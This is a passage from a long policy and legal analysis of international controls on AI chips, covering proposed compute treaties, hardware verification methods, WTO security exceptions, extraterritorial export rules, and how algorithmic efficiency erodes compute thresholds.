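| Article VIII: amendments and regular reviews | No counterpart, though members can reassess a state that comes into compliance |
| Article IX: a cutoff date that defines the nuclear powers | No counterpart; any state can qualify |
| Article X: withdrawal after three months' notice | No counterpart; a state outside the scheme would lose access to new chips |

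The agreement lacks several clauses that a buyer would want. A government could meet every standard and still have no legal claim to a single chip, because the agreement forbids some sales without requiring any. However, the standards would apply to American developers as well as foreign ones, whereas the nuclear treaty does not require the five nuclear powers to accept inspection. The leading countries could keep their advanced AI but would have to let others check how they developed it.

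*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) proposes a stricter agreement, with a "Compute Pause Button" that would stop anyone from training a model above an agreed amount of computing. A global registry, quotas on chip production and limits built into chips would enforce the threshold, and experts would revise it as training methods improved. This suits people who think even supervised training could end in catastrophe. But it offers governments less in return for joining, since they would give up the most powerful models along with some of their freedom to trade.

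### What chips could prove

An agreement of either kind depends on knowing where chips are and what they are doing. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rated twenty technical and administrative methods by how close they were to practical use. The main ones for a treaty are these:

| What inspectors would want to know | How they might find out | Readiness in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
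| Is there a large data centre here? | Electricity use and site visits | Usable now |
| Who has a particular chip? | A registry of chips | Near term |
| Where is the chip? | The time it takes to answer a signal | Near term |
| How much computing has it done? | A tamper-resistant counter on the chip | Needs research |
| What training did it carry out? | Saved records that inspectors can recalculate | Needs research |
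| Did several governments approve the training run? | Chips that start only with all their digital signatures | Speculative |

The location check relies on the speed of light. A server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the answer arrives within two milliseconds, the chip is at most 300 kilometres from the server. A smuggler could delay the answer, which would make the chip seem further away, but could not make it arrive sooner. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years.

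Checking what a chip has trained is much harder. During training, a model's weights change slightly with each batch of data. The chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights and send inspectors a short digital fingerprint of it. Inspectors could later choose two successive snapshots, rerun the training from the first using the data that the developer claims to have used, and see whether it produces the second. They would need a computer that both sides trusted, and researchers have not yet shown that such a test is secure and efficient enough for the largest training runs.

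Nvidia's H100 already has counters that record its operations, but they were designed for finding faults, and the chip's control software can access them, so a government could falsify the counts. Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop tamper-resistant features, and that the features would take another four years to become widespread. If work started in 2026, they would be widespread by about 2032 to 2034. Ansari thinks the few countries that now dominate chipmaking may lose that position between 2032 and 2036, after which they could no longer insist on such features. Governments that want them would therefore need to start soon.

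Rival countries would also have to trust the chips. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III*, of a series on guarantees built into hardware, suggest that two blocs could each supply a security processor, and that the device would lock if the two disagreed. International inspectors would watch the factories and take apart a random sample of finished devices. If they tested one in every 1,000, and a government had tampered with 1,000 devices, their chance of finding at least one would be:

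1 − (1 − 0.001)^1,000 ≈ 63 per cent

With 100 altered devices, the chance of detection falls to about 10 per cent. Sampling is therefore better at catching a large secret data centre than a small theft, and a thief might need only one compromised device to copy a powerful model. Ansari argues that a treaty can work without unbreakable chips, as long as tampering leaves traces that inspectors can find later. The IAEA's seals work in much the same way.

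Some proposals go further and would let an outside authority switch chips off remotely. The IAEA has no such power over reactors, and Ansari expects importing countries to reject the idea if a few chipmaking states control the switch. Requiring several governments to agree before anyone could use it would help, but nobody has designed such a system in detail.

### Cooperation and denial compared

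Gallagher and her colleagues at the University of Maryland compared how well different kinds of control worked during and after the Cold War. In what they call cooperative management, suppliers and buyers agree on acceptable uses and on ways to check them. The alternatives all rely on denial, by one country, by a group of allies against its adversaries, or by suppliers against would-be buyers. The researchers conclude that cooperative arrangements were weaker than many people wanted, but more stable and successful than denial. Denial slowed determined governments but rarely stopped them, and it encouraged them to develop the technology themselves.

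This evidence is useful, but the comparison is imperfect. Both superpowers wanted to keep nuclear weapons from spreading, even to their own allies, but they had no such shared interest in conventional military technology. Cooperation may have lasted longer in the nuclear field because the governments already agreed on the aim. Nuclear suppliers also kept refusing sales while the treaty was in place, so the record cannot show how cooperation would have fared without those refusals.

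The study also examined five newer technologies, including quantum computers and computer vision. It found denial both practical and desirable only for hypersonic weapons technology, and only if the aim was to limit how many countries had it. It concluded that controls on quantum computers could work for a while, but that the danger was not clear enough to win broad support for them. Governments began adopting controls on quantum computers within a year. The study did not assess AI chips separately. It called cooperative management the least plausible option in the political climate of 2023, but added that it might eventually be the only practical one.

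### A new hierarchy?

Belfield accepts that critics could say a chip agreement, like the nuclear treaty, creates two classes of state. He expects this complaint particularly from large importers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. He replies that export controls already divide countries, and that his agreement would at least give the restricted ones a way to qualify.

That would be an improvement for a country that now waits for a licence from Washington without knowing why officials hesitate. But it matters who writes the standards. Belfield expects them to come from cooperation between government AI safety institutes, and he lists as members the United States, its European and Asian allies, Canada, Australia and Singapore. India and Brazil helped negotiate the IAEA's terms before either could build a bomb. A chip agreement would need to give importers a similar role if it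 is to meet the claim to equal access more fully than American licensing does.

### Why would the leaders join?

The United States already restricts chip sales around the world without anyone's permission and may see little reason to share control, but supporters of an agreement argue that it cannot sustain these restrictions alone. An American official admitted to Reuters that the October 2022 controls would "lose effectiveness over time" unless other countries joined. The American nuclear monopoly lasted only four years, and rules that a leader negotiates early may still bind its rivals after they catch up. However, this argument persuades only a government that expects to lose its lead.

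China is a harder case. Belfield thinks the agency would probably begin without China because of its rivalry with the United States, its objections to chip controls and American fears of espionage. He suggests the agreement might be a way for China to regain access to chips. But in 2026 Beijing kept out most of the H200s that Washington had approved, so access to American chips may be a weaker incentive than he assumed. An agreement without China would leave one of the two leading AI powers free to train any model it liked, which would make the agreement more like CoCom than the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

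The superpowers cooperated on nuclear weapons because each feared what other countries would do with them, and China and the United States might still join an agreement for the same reason. Both governments would have to believe that a badly run AI project abroad could seriously harm them. Even so, in 1946 the United States and the Soviet Union had both seen what a nuclear bomb could do, and they failed to agree on how to control it.

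### How long would it take?

Twenty-two years passed between Baruch's speech and the opening of the Non-Proliferation Treaty for signature. Belfield concedes that the institutions he proposes might also take years or decades, while AI changes much faster than nuclear technology did. He and Ansari recommend starting with measures that would be useful even if the talks failed, such as national rules for AI developers and a registry of chips. These measures can be fragile too. Belfield wanted to build partly on an American order that made developers report their largest training runs, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

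In 2023 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, supported the idea of an AI agency modelled on the IAEA. On 23 November 2026 he called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026), but he has no power to compel them. A year might be long enough to agree on principles and perhaps on the outline of an agency. More than three and a half years passed between Eisenhower's speech and the IAEA's founding, even though its members had put off the question of compulsory inspections.

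## Does international law limit export controls?

Until governments negotiate a new agreement on AI, their existing treaties set the main legal limits on their export controls. Under the Nicaragua judgment, a state may stop trading unless a treaty or similar obligation forbids it. The General Assembly's declaration on the right to development is not a treaty, but the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which the World Trade Organization (WTO) administers, is one. The United States, China, Taiwan, Malaysia and Brazil belong to the WTO. Iran and North Korea do not, so they cannot use its rules against a supplier.

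A separate body of law governs jurisdiction, meaning how far one state may regulate what people do in another. It matters for chips because the United States applies its controls to goods that never enter its territory.

### The ban on export restrictions

Article XI of the GATT forbids members from restricting exports to one another through quotas, "export licences or other measures". It allows export taxes and makes exceptions for such things as food shortages, but not for security. Article I requires a member that grants an advantage to goods going to one country, including easier export formalities, to grant it to like goods going to every other member.

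These articles give importers part of what they want from equal access. They forbid governments from blocking companies' sales or treating some destinations worse than others, but they do not oblige any company to sell.

Read literally, the articles prohibit many export controls. In 1988 a GATT panel, a small group of experts appointed to hear a dispute, found that Japan had broken Article XI, partly because it took up to three months to license some semiconductor exports. In 1999 a WTO panel held that an import licence is a restriction if officials may refuse it at their discretion, and Article XI covers imports and exports in the same sentence. BIS's presumption of denial restricts trade much more than a three-month delay does.

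Jaffe (2026), in *Export Controls Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade*, nevertheless considers it a close question whether American chip controls break these articles. The United States could argue that "export licences" means only the licences that governments use to share out a quota. It could also cite a ruling on Chinese raw materials, which suggests that a licence is lawful if it merely carries out a restriction that another clause permits. The first argument is hard to reconcile with the 1999 ruling. The second depends on whether the other clause, here the GATT's security exception, would permit the controls.

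No panel has ruled on export controls imposed for security. GATT members came closest in 1949, when Czechoslovakia complained about American licences for exports to Eastern Europe. An American official had said that the controls covered goods that would add to "the military potential" of the buyer. Czechoslovakia replied that practically anything could do that, including the products of peaceful industry. The members rejected its complaint by 17 votes to 1. They relied on the security exception and did not decide whether the licences broke Article I. They gave little reasoning, so the vote is better evidence of Cold War loyalties than of what the treaty means.

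Article XI has been more effective where security was not an issue. In 2014 the United States, the European Union and Japan won a case against Chinese export quotas on rare earths. China did not rely on the security exception in that case.

### The security exception

Article XXI allows members to break the GATT's other rules for the sake of security. Weiler, Arato and colleagues (2025), in *International Trade Law Through the Cases*, reproduce its text. A member may take action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests, but the action must fall under one of three grounds:

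- **Nuclear material:** it relates to fissionable materials, such as enriched uranium and plutonium, or to the materials they come from.
- **Military supply:** it relates to trade in arms, or to trade in other goods "directly or indirectly for the purpose of supplying a military establishment".
- **Emergency:** the member takes it "in time of war or other emergency in international relations".

Another paragraph lets members carry out their UN Charter obligations to maintain peace and security, for example by enforcing a Security Council embargo. It does not cover commitments from other sources, such as the NPT or the nuclear suppliers' guidelines. A member may also withhold information if it considers that disclosure would harm its essential security interests.

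International law provides a specific ground for restricting exports of nuclear material, but not of computing. A government can therefore restrict uranium sales without showing that the buyer is supplying an army or that there is an international crisis, whereas it normally has to show one of these to restrict chip sales.

### Who decides what counts as security?

The United States has long argued that the exception is self-judging, meaning that each member decides whether it applies. On this reading, the words "which it considers" cover the three grounds as well as the need for action. A panel could then only note that a member had invoked Article XXI.

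A panel first tested this argument in a case about Russia's restrictions on Ukrainian goods crossing its territory to reach Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. Its report, the WTO's *Russia* (2019), rejected the American reading, which Russia shared. The panel reasoned that the three grounds would serve no purpose if a member could decide for itself whether it had met them. It divided the decision as follows:

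1. The panel decides, on the facts, whether one of the grounds applies.
2. The member defines its own essential security interests, but in good faith. These are interests such as protecting its territory and people from outside threats and keeping order at home. The further the situation is from armed conflict, the more fully the member must explain them.
3. The panel checks that the action could plausibly protect those interests.
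4. The member alone decides whether the action is necessary.

Russia won under this test. The panel found that Russia's relations with Ukraine had amounted to an emergency since 2014, regardless of who had caused it, and that restricting traffic across their border was not an implausible response.

The test is easy to pass once a ground applies, but the panel warned members against "re-labelling trade interests" as security interests. The panel also drew on the 1947 negotiations over the text, which the United States had proposed. The American delegate said that an exception for anything related to security "would permit anything under the sun", and that the drafters wanted to keep countries from using it to protect their industries. But he also supported countries that restrict exports in an emergency, saying that the emergency ground was meant for situations like the two years before the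 United States entered the Second World War, when it had kept its exports "under rigid control".

Later panels have applied the test more strictly. In 2020, one panel found that Saudi Arabia faced an emergency in its relations with Qatar, but that the emergency did not explain its failure to prosecute a Saudi broadcaster for pirating a Qatari company's programmes.

In December 2022 the United States lost four WTO cases over its tariffs of 25 per cent on steel and 10 per cent on aluminium. In the case brought by China, the panel did not find that the tariffs responded to a war or other emergency, and it recommended that the United States bring them into line with the GATT (WTO, 2022). Later that month another panel ruled against an American requirement to label goods from Hong Kong as Chinese. According to Jaffe, that panel defined an emergency as a situation "of the utmost gravity" that amounts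 to a breakdown or near-breakdown in relations between states.

The United States rejected these rulings. Adam Hodge, a spokesman for the US trade representative, said on the day of the steel decisions that the WTO had "no authority to second-guess" how a member responds to threats, according to Third World Network.

The United States could also keep the rulings from taking effect. The losing side may appeal to the WTO's Appellate Body, and a panel's report is not final until that body has dealt with the appeal. But the Appellate Body has had too few members to hear a case since December 2019, because the United States blocked new appointments. The US appeals against the steel and labelling reports in January 2023 therefore suspended those reports indefinitely.

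China, the European Union, Japan and several other World Trade Organization members have agreed to use arbitration for appeals among themselves. The European Union or Japan could therefore get a final ruling on China's export licences for rare earths, but China cannot get one on American chip controls unless the United States cooperates.

### China's complaint over chips

On 12 December 2022, three days after the steel rulings, China requested consultations with the United States, the first stage of a WTO dispute, over the October chip controls. The US trade representative's web page *Measures on Certain Semiconductor and other Products, and Related Services and Technologies* lists China's claims, which include alleged breaches of Articles I and XI and of treaties on services, investment and intellectual property.

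According to Jaffe, China argued that the American control list covered about 2,800 items, compared with about 1,800 under international agreements. China also quoted American export law's stated aim of maintaining American leadership in science and technology. It called the controls a disguised restriction on trade that no security exception could justify.

The United States agreed to consultations but said that national security was a political matter that the WTO could not review. Taiwan asked to join, pointing out that its chip industry earned 26 per cent of the world's semiconductor revenue in 2021. The United States accepted its request but turned down a similar one from Russia.

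China has since expanded its complaint three times, most recently in January 2025, but Jaffe reports that the case has not gone to a panel. The US trade representative's page still lists it as pending. China may see little point in winning a ruling that the United States can keep from taking effect by appealing. It may also not want a panel to examine arguments that other countries could use against China's own controls.

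### How three export controls would fare

Suppose France refuses an export licence for a coolant pump meant for a reactor in Brazil. A pump is not fissionable material, so France would have to show that its refusal relates to such material. WTO judges have read "relating to" as requiring "a close and genuine relationship" between a measure and its aim. France could meet this standard fairly easily, because the pump is made for a reactor that uses uranium and produces plutonium.

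France's motive would matter too. Michel's *Constraints Imposed on International Nuclear Trade by Nuclear Export Control Regimes* contrasts a narrow reading of Article XXI, which allows limits on nuclear trade for non-proliferation reasons, with a wide one that would also let a country hold back nuclear goods to protect its energy supply. The 2019 test supports the narrow reading because it requires a state to act in good faith to protect an essential security interest. France should therefore win if it doubted Brazil's intentions, but lose if it wanted to protect a French reactor builder. France could also cite Resolution 1540, but the resolution would justify having a licensing system more than refusing this particular pump.

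#### An AI chip for China

Suppose the United States refuses to let Nvidia sell H100s to a Chinese internet company. The emergency ground looks weak because relations between the two countries, though tense, are hardly near breakdown while a trade truce is in force. The nuclear ground is also weak. BIS mentioned the modelling of nuclear explosions in 2022, but the controls cover chips for every purpose.

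Jaffe thinks the United States would do better to rely on military supply, and finds a test by the scholar Kentaro Ikeda persuasive. Under this test, a panel would consider how likely the goods are to reach a military establishment, how militarily sensitive and how widely used they are, and whether the exporting country faces military tension. Ikeda suggests that chips built to military specifications might count as "implements of war", but that powerful commercial chips might not, so a panel would have to ask where those were going. Jaffe cites a 2024 Reuters report that the Chinese military had obtained Nvidia chips despite the ban.

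That report supports refusing chips to military buyers and to companies likely to supply them, but it gives weaker support for refusing them to nearly everyone in China. The treaty refers to trade "for the purpose of" supplying a military establishment, and a video game company does not buy chips for that purpose. The United States can answer that military-civil fusion makes it impossible to tell military buyers from civilian ones, and that the treaty's word "indirectly" covers goods that pass through civilian hands. Svetlicinii and Su describe the treatment of dual-use goods under this ground as unsettled (*The Unsettled Governance of the Dual-Use Items under Article XXI(b)(ii) GATT*).

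The January 2026 rule made the American position harder to defend. Its ban on military users fits the military-supply ground, but its limit on sales to half the number of chips shipped to American customers is a quota, which Article XI forbids. A limit meant to keep China's computing power below that of the United States also looks like protection for a technological lead. A panel might therefore uphold some of the conditions and reject others. *The Dangers of AI Nationalism and Beggar-Thy-Neighbour Policies* (Aaronson, 2025) calls the United States "an extreme example" of a country that restricts what its competitors need to develop AI, and says such policies could breach trade rules.

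#### A chip for a Malaysian data centre

The United States would find it hardest to defend the licence requirement it introduced in November 2026 for chips going to Malaysia. Malaysia could complain under Article I that chips for most other countries need no licence. The exemption for recipients with American parent companies is harder to challenge under Article I, because that article compares destinations and the American-owned and Malaysian-owned data centres are both in Malaysia. Malaysia could also challenge the licence requirement itself under Article XI.

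The United States has no emergency in its relations with Malaysia. To rely on the exception for military supply, it would have to argue that some chips would pass from Malaysia to China and then to the Chinese military. Evidence of smuggling would support that argument, as would the exception's coverage of goods supplied "indirectly". But the case for controlling an individual sale weakens with each additional step, especially if the buyer has a clean record.

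If a Chinese company rents chips in Malaysia, the chips stay there and only a service crosses the border. Remote access therefore falls under the WTO's General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS). Its security exception closely follows the GATT's, but refers to services supplied "directly or indirectly for the purpose of provisioning a military establishment". Members must also inform the WTO, as fully as possible, of measures they take under the exception.

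The services treaty has no equivalent of Article XI's general ban on export restrictions, so a complaint about a ban on renting out chips would probably have to be based on discrimination or unfair administration. The November rule falls partly under each treaty because it makes BIS's permission to export a chip, which is a good, depend on the services the data centre will sell. Malaysia could therefore challenge it under the GATT, and the United States would then have to explain why a civilian computing service amounts to military supply.

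### When may a state regulate conduct abroad?

The United States uses its foreign direct product rule to restrict other countries' exports, including Taiwan's, of goods made with American technology. Even if trade law allowed the United States to restrict its own exports, it might not be allowed to restrict Taiwan's. That depends on the rules of jurisdiction, which come mostly from customary international law.

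Under international law, a state may not send its officials to enforce its laws in another country without that country's permission, but it may sometimes make laws about what people do there. In the *Lotus* case of 1927, about a collision between a French and a Turkish ship, the Permanent Court of International Justice held that states had wide freedom to make such laws unless a rule forbade it. Many lawyers now start from the opposite presumption and expect a state to show a genuine connection with what it regulates.

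The table applies the usual connections to the earlier example of a chip designed in Britain, made in Taiwan and sold to a Malaysian company.

| Basis of jurisdiction | What a state may regulate | Does it cover the sale? |
|---|---|---|
| Territory | Conduct within its borders | No, although the factory's machines may have come from the United States |
| Effects | Conduct abroad with a substantial effect at home | Doubtful, since any effect is remote |
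| Nationality | Its own citizens and companies, wherever they are | No, since no American takes part |
| Protection of the state | Conduct abroad that threatens its security or a few other basic interests, such as spying or forging its currency | Possibly, if the chip is likely to reach a hostile military |
| Harm to nationals | Some conduct abroad that harms its citizens | No |
| Universal concern | Crimes such as piracy and genocide | No |

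The origin of technology is not on the list. The United States therefore has to either rely mainly on protecting its security or persuade other states to accept a new kind of connection. It tried to persuade them in 1982.

### The Siberian pipeline dispute

In December 1981 Poland's communist government imposed martial law. President Reagan blamed the Soviet Union and stopped American companies from selling it oil and gas equipment, including parts for a pipeline that would carry Siberian gas to Western Europe. European companies had already signed contracts to supply the pipeline. In June 1982 Reagan extended the ban to foreign subsidiaries of American companies and to foreign companies that made equipment under American licences.

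The European Community protested that the extension broke international law. It argued that goods and technology have no nationality, so a state has no authority over them, or over the people who hold them, once they are abroad. Britain used a 1980 law to forbid several companies from obeying the American ban. France ordered Dresser France, a subsidiary of a Texas company, to deliver its compressors. When Dresser France complied, the United States cut it off from American goods.

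That September, a Dutch court ordered Sensor, a Dutch subsidiary of an American company, to deliver instruments intended for the Soviet Union. Sensor had refused to deliver them because of the ban. The court held that Sensor was a Dutch company, that the sale would have no direct effect in the United States, and that American foreign policy aims were not the kind of security interest that justified regulating conduct abroad.

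Reagan lifted the ban in November 1982, after talks with the allies about a common policy on trade with the Soviet Union. The United States never conceded that the ban had been unlawful, and no international court ruled on it. The dispute is still good evidence that the closest allies of the United States rejected the idea that a country keeps jurisdiction over its technology after exporting it.

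### Is the foreign direct product rule lawful?

The present rule has a weaker connection to the United States than the 1982 ban in one respect. Dresser France had an American owner, and the licensees at least had agreements with American companies, whereas a Taiwanese factory may come under the present rule because of one essential machine. But the security argument for the present rule is stronger, because advanced chips have clearer military uses than gas compressors.

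Critics object most to the versions of the rule that apply to organisations on the Entity List. The rule for advanced chips covers only products that the United States has identified as sensitive, but some of the Entity List versions cover almost anything made with the help of American technology. In 2023 BIS imposed a $300 million penalty on Seagate, a company legally based in Ireland with offices in California, for selling hard drives to the Chinese company Huawei. Seagate needed no licence to sell the drives to most customers, but the rule covered sales to Huawei because the drives were made with equipment that was itself a product of controlled American technology.

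If BIS does not consider a hard drive dangerous in itself, it has to show that the customer is dangerous. That claim is plausible for a missile factory, but much less so for a company whose business is mostly civilian. Critics add that the United States suspended the Affiliates Rule as part of a trade deal, which suggests that the rule was not needed to protect national security.

Defenders can reply that states have always had wide freedom to judge threats to their own security, and that a dangerous buyer can use ordinary goods. They can also point out that most allied governments have not protested as they did in 1982, though this is partly because of American concessions. In 2022 the United States exempted countries with similar controls from its foreign direct product rule for Russia, and in 2024 it exempted Japan and the Netherlands from a new version for chipmaking equipment. The exemptions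 may suggest that allies accept the method, or that the United States knows it needs their consent.

China objects to the rule, and since 2021 its regulations have let it forbid companies to comply with foreign laws of this kind. But it used much the same method in its own rare-earth rules of October 2025. If more states use this method and others do not protest, the origin of technology could gradually become an accepted basis of jurisdiction. So far the practice is too recent and too disputed for that.

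Another defence is that the United States does not regulate the Taiwanese factory, but only refuses to sell machines and software to factories that ignore its conditions, as any exporter may. This is persuasive when BIS puts a factory on the Entity List, because the United States is then controlling only goods over which it already has a claim. It does not justify fining foreign companies or prosecuting their managers, who can face up to 20 years in prison for a wilful breach of American export law. Those penalties treat a sale between two foreign companies as an offence against American law, so the United States needs a basis for jurisdiction over the sale.

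The rule is therefore easiest to defend when it covers a listed chip going to a military user, and hardest when it covers an unlisted product going to a civilian. The Malaysian sale falls in between, because the chip is sensitive but the United States may have no evidence against the buyer.

A foreign government would struggle to get a court to decide whether American export controls break international law. The United States withdrew its general acceptance of the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction during the Nicaragua case, so it would have to agree to be sued. American law does not let foreign governments or companies enforce WTO rules in American courts. A company could argue instead that BIS had exceeded its powers under the 2018 export control act, which covers items "subject to the jurisdiction of the United States". But American judges rarely overrule the government on national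 security. In 2022 an appeals court refused to suspend the Entity List restrictions on Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile company that BIS had listed over alleged forced labour.

Governments can still order their companies not to comply with American export controls, as Britain and France did in 1982. Taiwan could assert its authority over its own exports this way, but its chip factories would risk losing their American supplies.

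## Are AI chips enough like nuclear material?

Trade law has a special exception for fissile material and none for computing, but supporters of chip controls think governments should treat the two much the same. The nuclear rules depend on physical properties of plutonium and enriched uranium, and AI chips share only some of those properties.

| Property | Plutonium and highly enriched uranium | Advanced AI chips |
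|---|---|---|
| Amount that matters | 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 10,000 or more H100s in 2026, and fewer each year |
| Civilian demand | Small; most power reactors run on fuel unfit for bombs | Millions of chips, in most industries |
| Producers | Few, though several states have built plants in secret | One to three companies at many steps |
| Ease of detection | Material leaves traces, but small plants can stay hidden | Large data centres are easy to find; small clusters are not |
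| Useful life | Thousands of years or more | A few years for leading models, longer for other work |
| Can the dangerous product be copied? | No, every bomb needs new material | Yes, model weights are a file |

### Eight kilograms or ten thousand chips

The IAEA plans its inspections around the "significant quantity", roughly the amount of material that might be enough to make one bomb. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* gives the current values as 8 kilograms for plutonium and 25 kilograms for the uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, which is at least 20 per cent uranium-235. Both values allow for material lost in manufacturing. Eight kilograms of plutonium metal would fit in a half-litre bottle.

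Some critics think these values are far too high. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* repeats a proposal by an American environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, to divide them by about eight, to roughly 1 and 3 kilograms. A skilled designer needs less material than a beginner, but physics sets a minimum, and nobody expects the amount needed to fall to a sixth within a year.

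No agency has set a significant quantity for chips. One rough equivalent is the number needed for a training run of 10^26 operations, the level at which the 2025 rule would have controlled model weights. To finish in about four months, a developer would need at least 10,000 H100s, and 20,000 to 30,000 at realistic speeds. 10,000 H100s fill 1,250 servers weighing about 160 tonnes. An inspector could lose track of a few hundred chips without much harm, but not of a few kilograms of plutonium.

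A significant quantity of plutonium corresponds to a known danger, but nobody has shown that a model becomes dangerous at 10^26 operations or at any other threshold.

### Few producers, many customers

Chips are easier to control at the source than nuclear goods. Haydn Belfield, who defends the comparison, notes in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that each dual-use item on the nuclear suppliers' list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. With so few sellers, it is less likely that one will carelessly sell what the others withhold.

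These figures make the difference look larger than it is, because they compare the narrowest points of the chip supply chain with the general-purpose equipment that nuclear programmes buy. The nuclear supply chain also has narrow points, as only four companies do nearly all the world's commercial uranium enrichment. The difficulty of going from buyer to producer matters more. Pakistan built a centrifuge plant with designs that A. Q. Khan had taken from the Netherlands, and Iran hid its plant at Natanz until 2002. A factory for leading chips is much harder to build or hide. According to Belfield, the existing supply chain took decades and trillions of dollars to create.

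The comparison between AI chips and nuclear material is weakest on civilian use. An article from the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) argues that a sharp line between civil and military nuclear programmes makes non-proliferation much easier, and that AI has no such line. A country can run power stations on imported fuel without enriching uranium to bomb grade or reprocessing plutonium, and the United States has nuclear energy arrangements with nearly 50 countries. The article goes too far in saying that reprocessing has no peaceful purpose, since France makes reactor fuel from the plutonium it recovers. But inspectors can still measure a physical difference, because ordinary reactors use uranium enriched to about 5 per cent, while bomb-makers want about 90.

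Chips have no equivalent of enrichment, because the same H100 can train a model to design pathogens or to read X-rays, and its owner can switch between the two in minutes. Legitimate orders are also very large. Companies asked to send 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips to China alone. Reactor suppliers have so few buyers that they can look closely at each one, but chip suppliers would have to judge thousands of ordinary businesses. This is probably one reason the United States has so often judged whole countries instead.

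### Finding a data centre and knowing what it does

A large data centre is easier to find than a centrifuge plant. Ten thousand H100s, with their servers and cooling, need about 14 megawatts of electricity, and Ansari notes that infrared cameras can detect the heat from an undeclared site. Small training runs are much less visible. BLOOM, a language model that an international group of researchers released in 2022, used an average of about 150 kilowatts during training, which would not stand out on a university campus.

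It is harder to check what AI chips are being used for than what has been done with nuclear material. Nuclear inspectors can wipe a surface with a cloth and find particles that show how far somebody has enriched uranium. Inspectors cannot tell AI training from a climate simulation by electricity use alone, and Ansari found no published figures on how often monitoring electricity use would raise false alarms.

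Software that also examines network traffic and processor activity has recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy, but only in data centres where nobody was trying to disguise it. Even with an error rate of 5 per cent, most alarms would be false where AI training is rare. If 10 of every 1,000 jobs at ordinary computing centres were AI training, and the software misjudged 5 per cent of each kind of job, it would flag about 59 jobs as training, of which about 50 would be false alarms.

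Inspectors would at least have longer to act on stolen chips than on stolen plutonium. The IAEA sets a "detection time", the longest time that may pass between a diversion and its discovery, according to a glossary reproduced by the NRC, the American nuclear regulator. For plutonium that is nearly ready for use in a bomb, the agency aims for about a month. A thief with 10,000 H100s would need several months to train a large model.

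### Old chips and copied models

Plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years, so a state can keep a stockpile for generations. AI chips go out of date within a few years, so a company competing with the leaders has to keep buying new ones, which gives suppliers some influence over it. Suppliers have less influence over a buyer that wants one particular dangerous capability, because better algorithms let the same chips do more each year.

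The ease of copying AI models weakens the comparison more. A country with one bomb needs several more kilograms of material to make a second, but anyone who obtains a trained model's weights can copy them at almost no cost. A trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fit on a portable drive. Scher calls AI systems "trivially copyable" and notes that smaller ones can run on consumer hardware, which chip controls do not cover.

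Chips still limit how many copies of an AI model someone can run at once. This limit matters for a cyberattack that needs thousands of AI agents working together, but it hardly matters for someone who wants advice on making a single pathogen.

### How fast a threshold decays

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing. If the computing needed falls by a factor of r each year, a model that takes C operations today will take this many after t years:

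operations needed = C ÷ r^t

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts r, the factor by which the computation needed to train a model of a given capability falls each year, at about 6. A model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would then take 36 times less in two years, or about 3 × 10^24. The November 2026 rule lets a data centre provide roughly 760 H100s to Chinese companies. Running at 40 per cent of full speed, those chips could finish that training run in about three and a half months.

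For this estimate, Ho and colleagues placed 179 models on one scale of ability, based on their scores in 38 benchmarks. To separate the effect of better algorithms from that of more computing, they compared models within three families of Meta's Llama models. The models in each family differ in size but share a training recipe, so the comparison shows how much ability extra computing adds. The researchers credited better algorithms with the improvement in leading models that extra computing could not explain.

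The result is very uncertain. It differed across the three families, and the plausible range is from no improvement to a fiftyfold fall each year.

| Yearly fall in computing needed | What 10^26 becomes after one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| Threefold | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| Sixfold | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| Fiftyfold | 2 × 10^24 | 4 × 10^22 |

The threefold figure comes from earlier research and appears in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), which adds that a dollar buys about 1.3 times as much computing each year. If algorithms also brought a sixfold gain each year, the cost of a given ability would fall by a factor of 7.8 annually. A $100 million training run would cost about $1.6 million two years later.

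Thresholds of this kind would have become less effective over time in the past too. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found that the computing needed to classify images as well as AlexNet, an influential 2012 program, fell 44-fold in seven years, or about 1.7-fold a year. That rate is slower, but the study measured image classifiers, so the difference does not prove that progress has sped up.

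The decay may be slower for small developers. Ho and colleagues assume that algorithms improve equally at every scale. But Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many innovations do little or even cause harm in small training runs and improve results only in large ones. A laboratory with a few hundred chips would then gain less from methods that leading companies developed for tens of thousands of chips, and might need more than 3 × 10^24 operations.

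### Anthropic's disclosure

In December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10^26 operations (Radar Digital, *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, 2026). Some of these models had advanced the frontier. backslashN (2026) wrote in a LessWrong post, *backslashN's Shortform*, that the total includes the later stages of training and that the news was bad for agreements based on monitoring computing. A control on model weights with a threshold of 10^26 operations, like the one BIS had deleted a few weeks earlier, would have missed most of Anthropic's new models.

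Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish similarly said that a regulatory threshold of 10^26 FLOPs alone could miss capable models, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He said this threshold had already left an incident involving the model-sharing company Hugging Face outside the rules. Since June, Anthropic has proposed a threshold of 10^25 FLOPs for large developers. McCandlish expected this to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals, because the company thinks it trains models more efficiently than they do.

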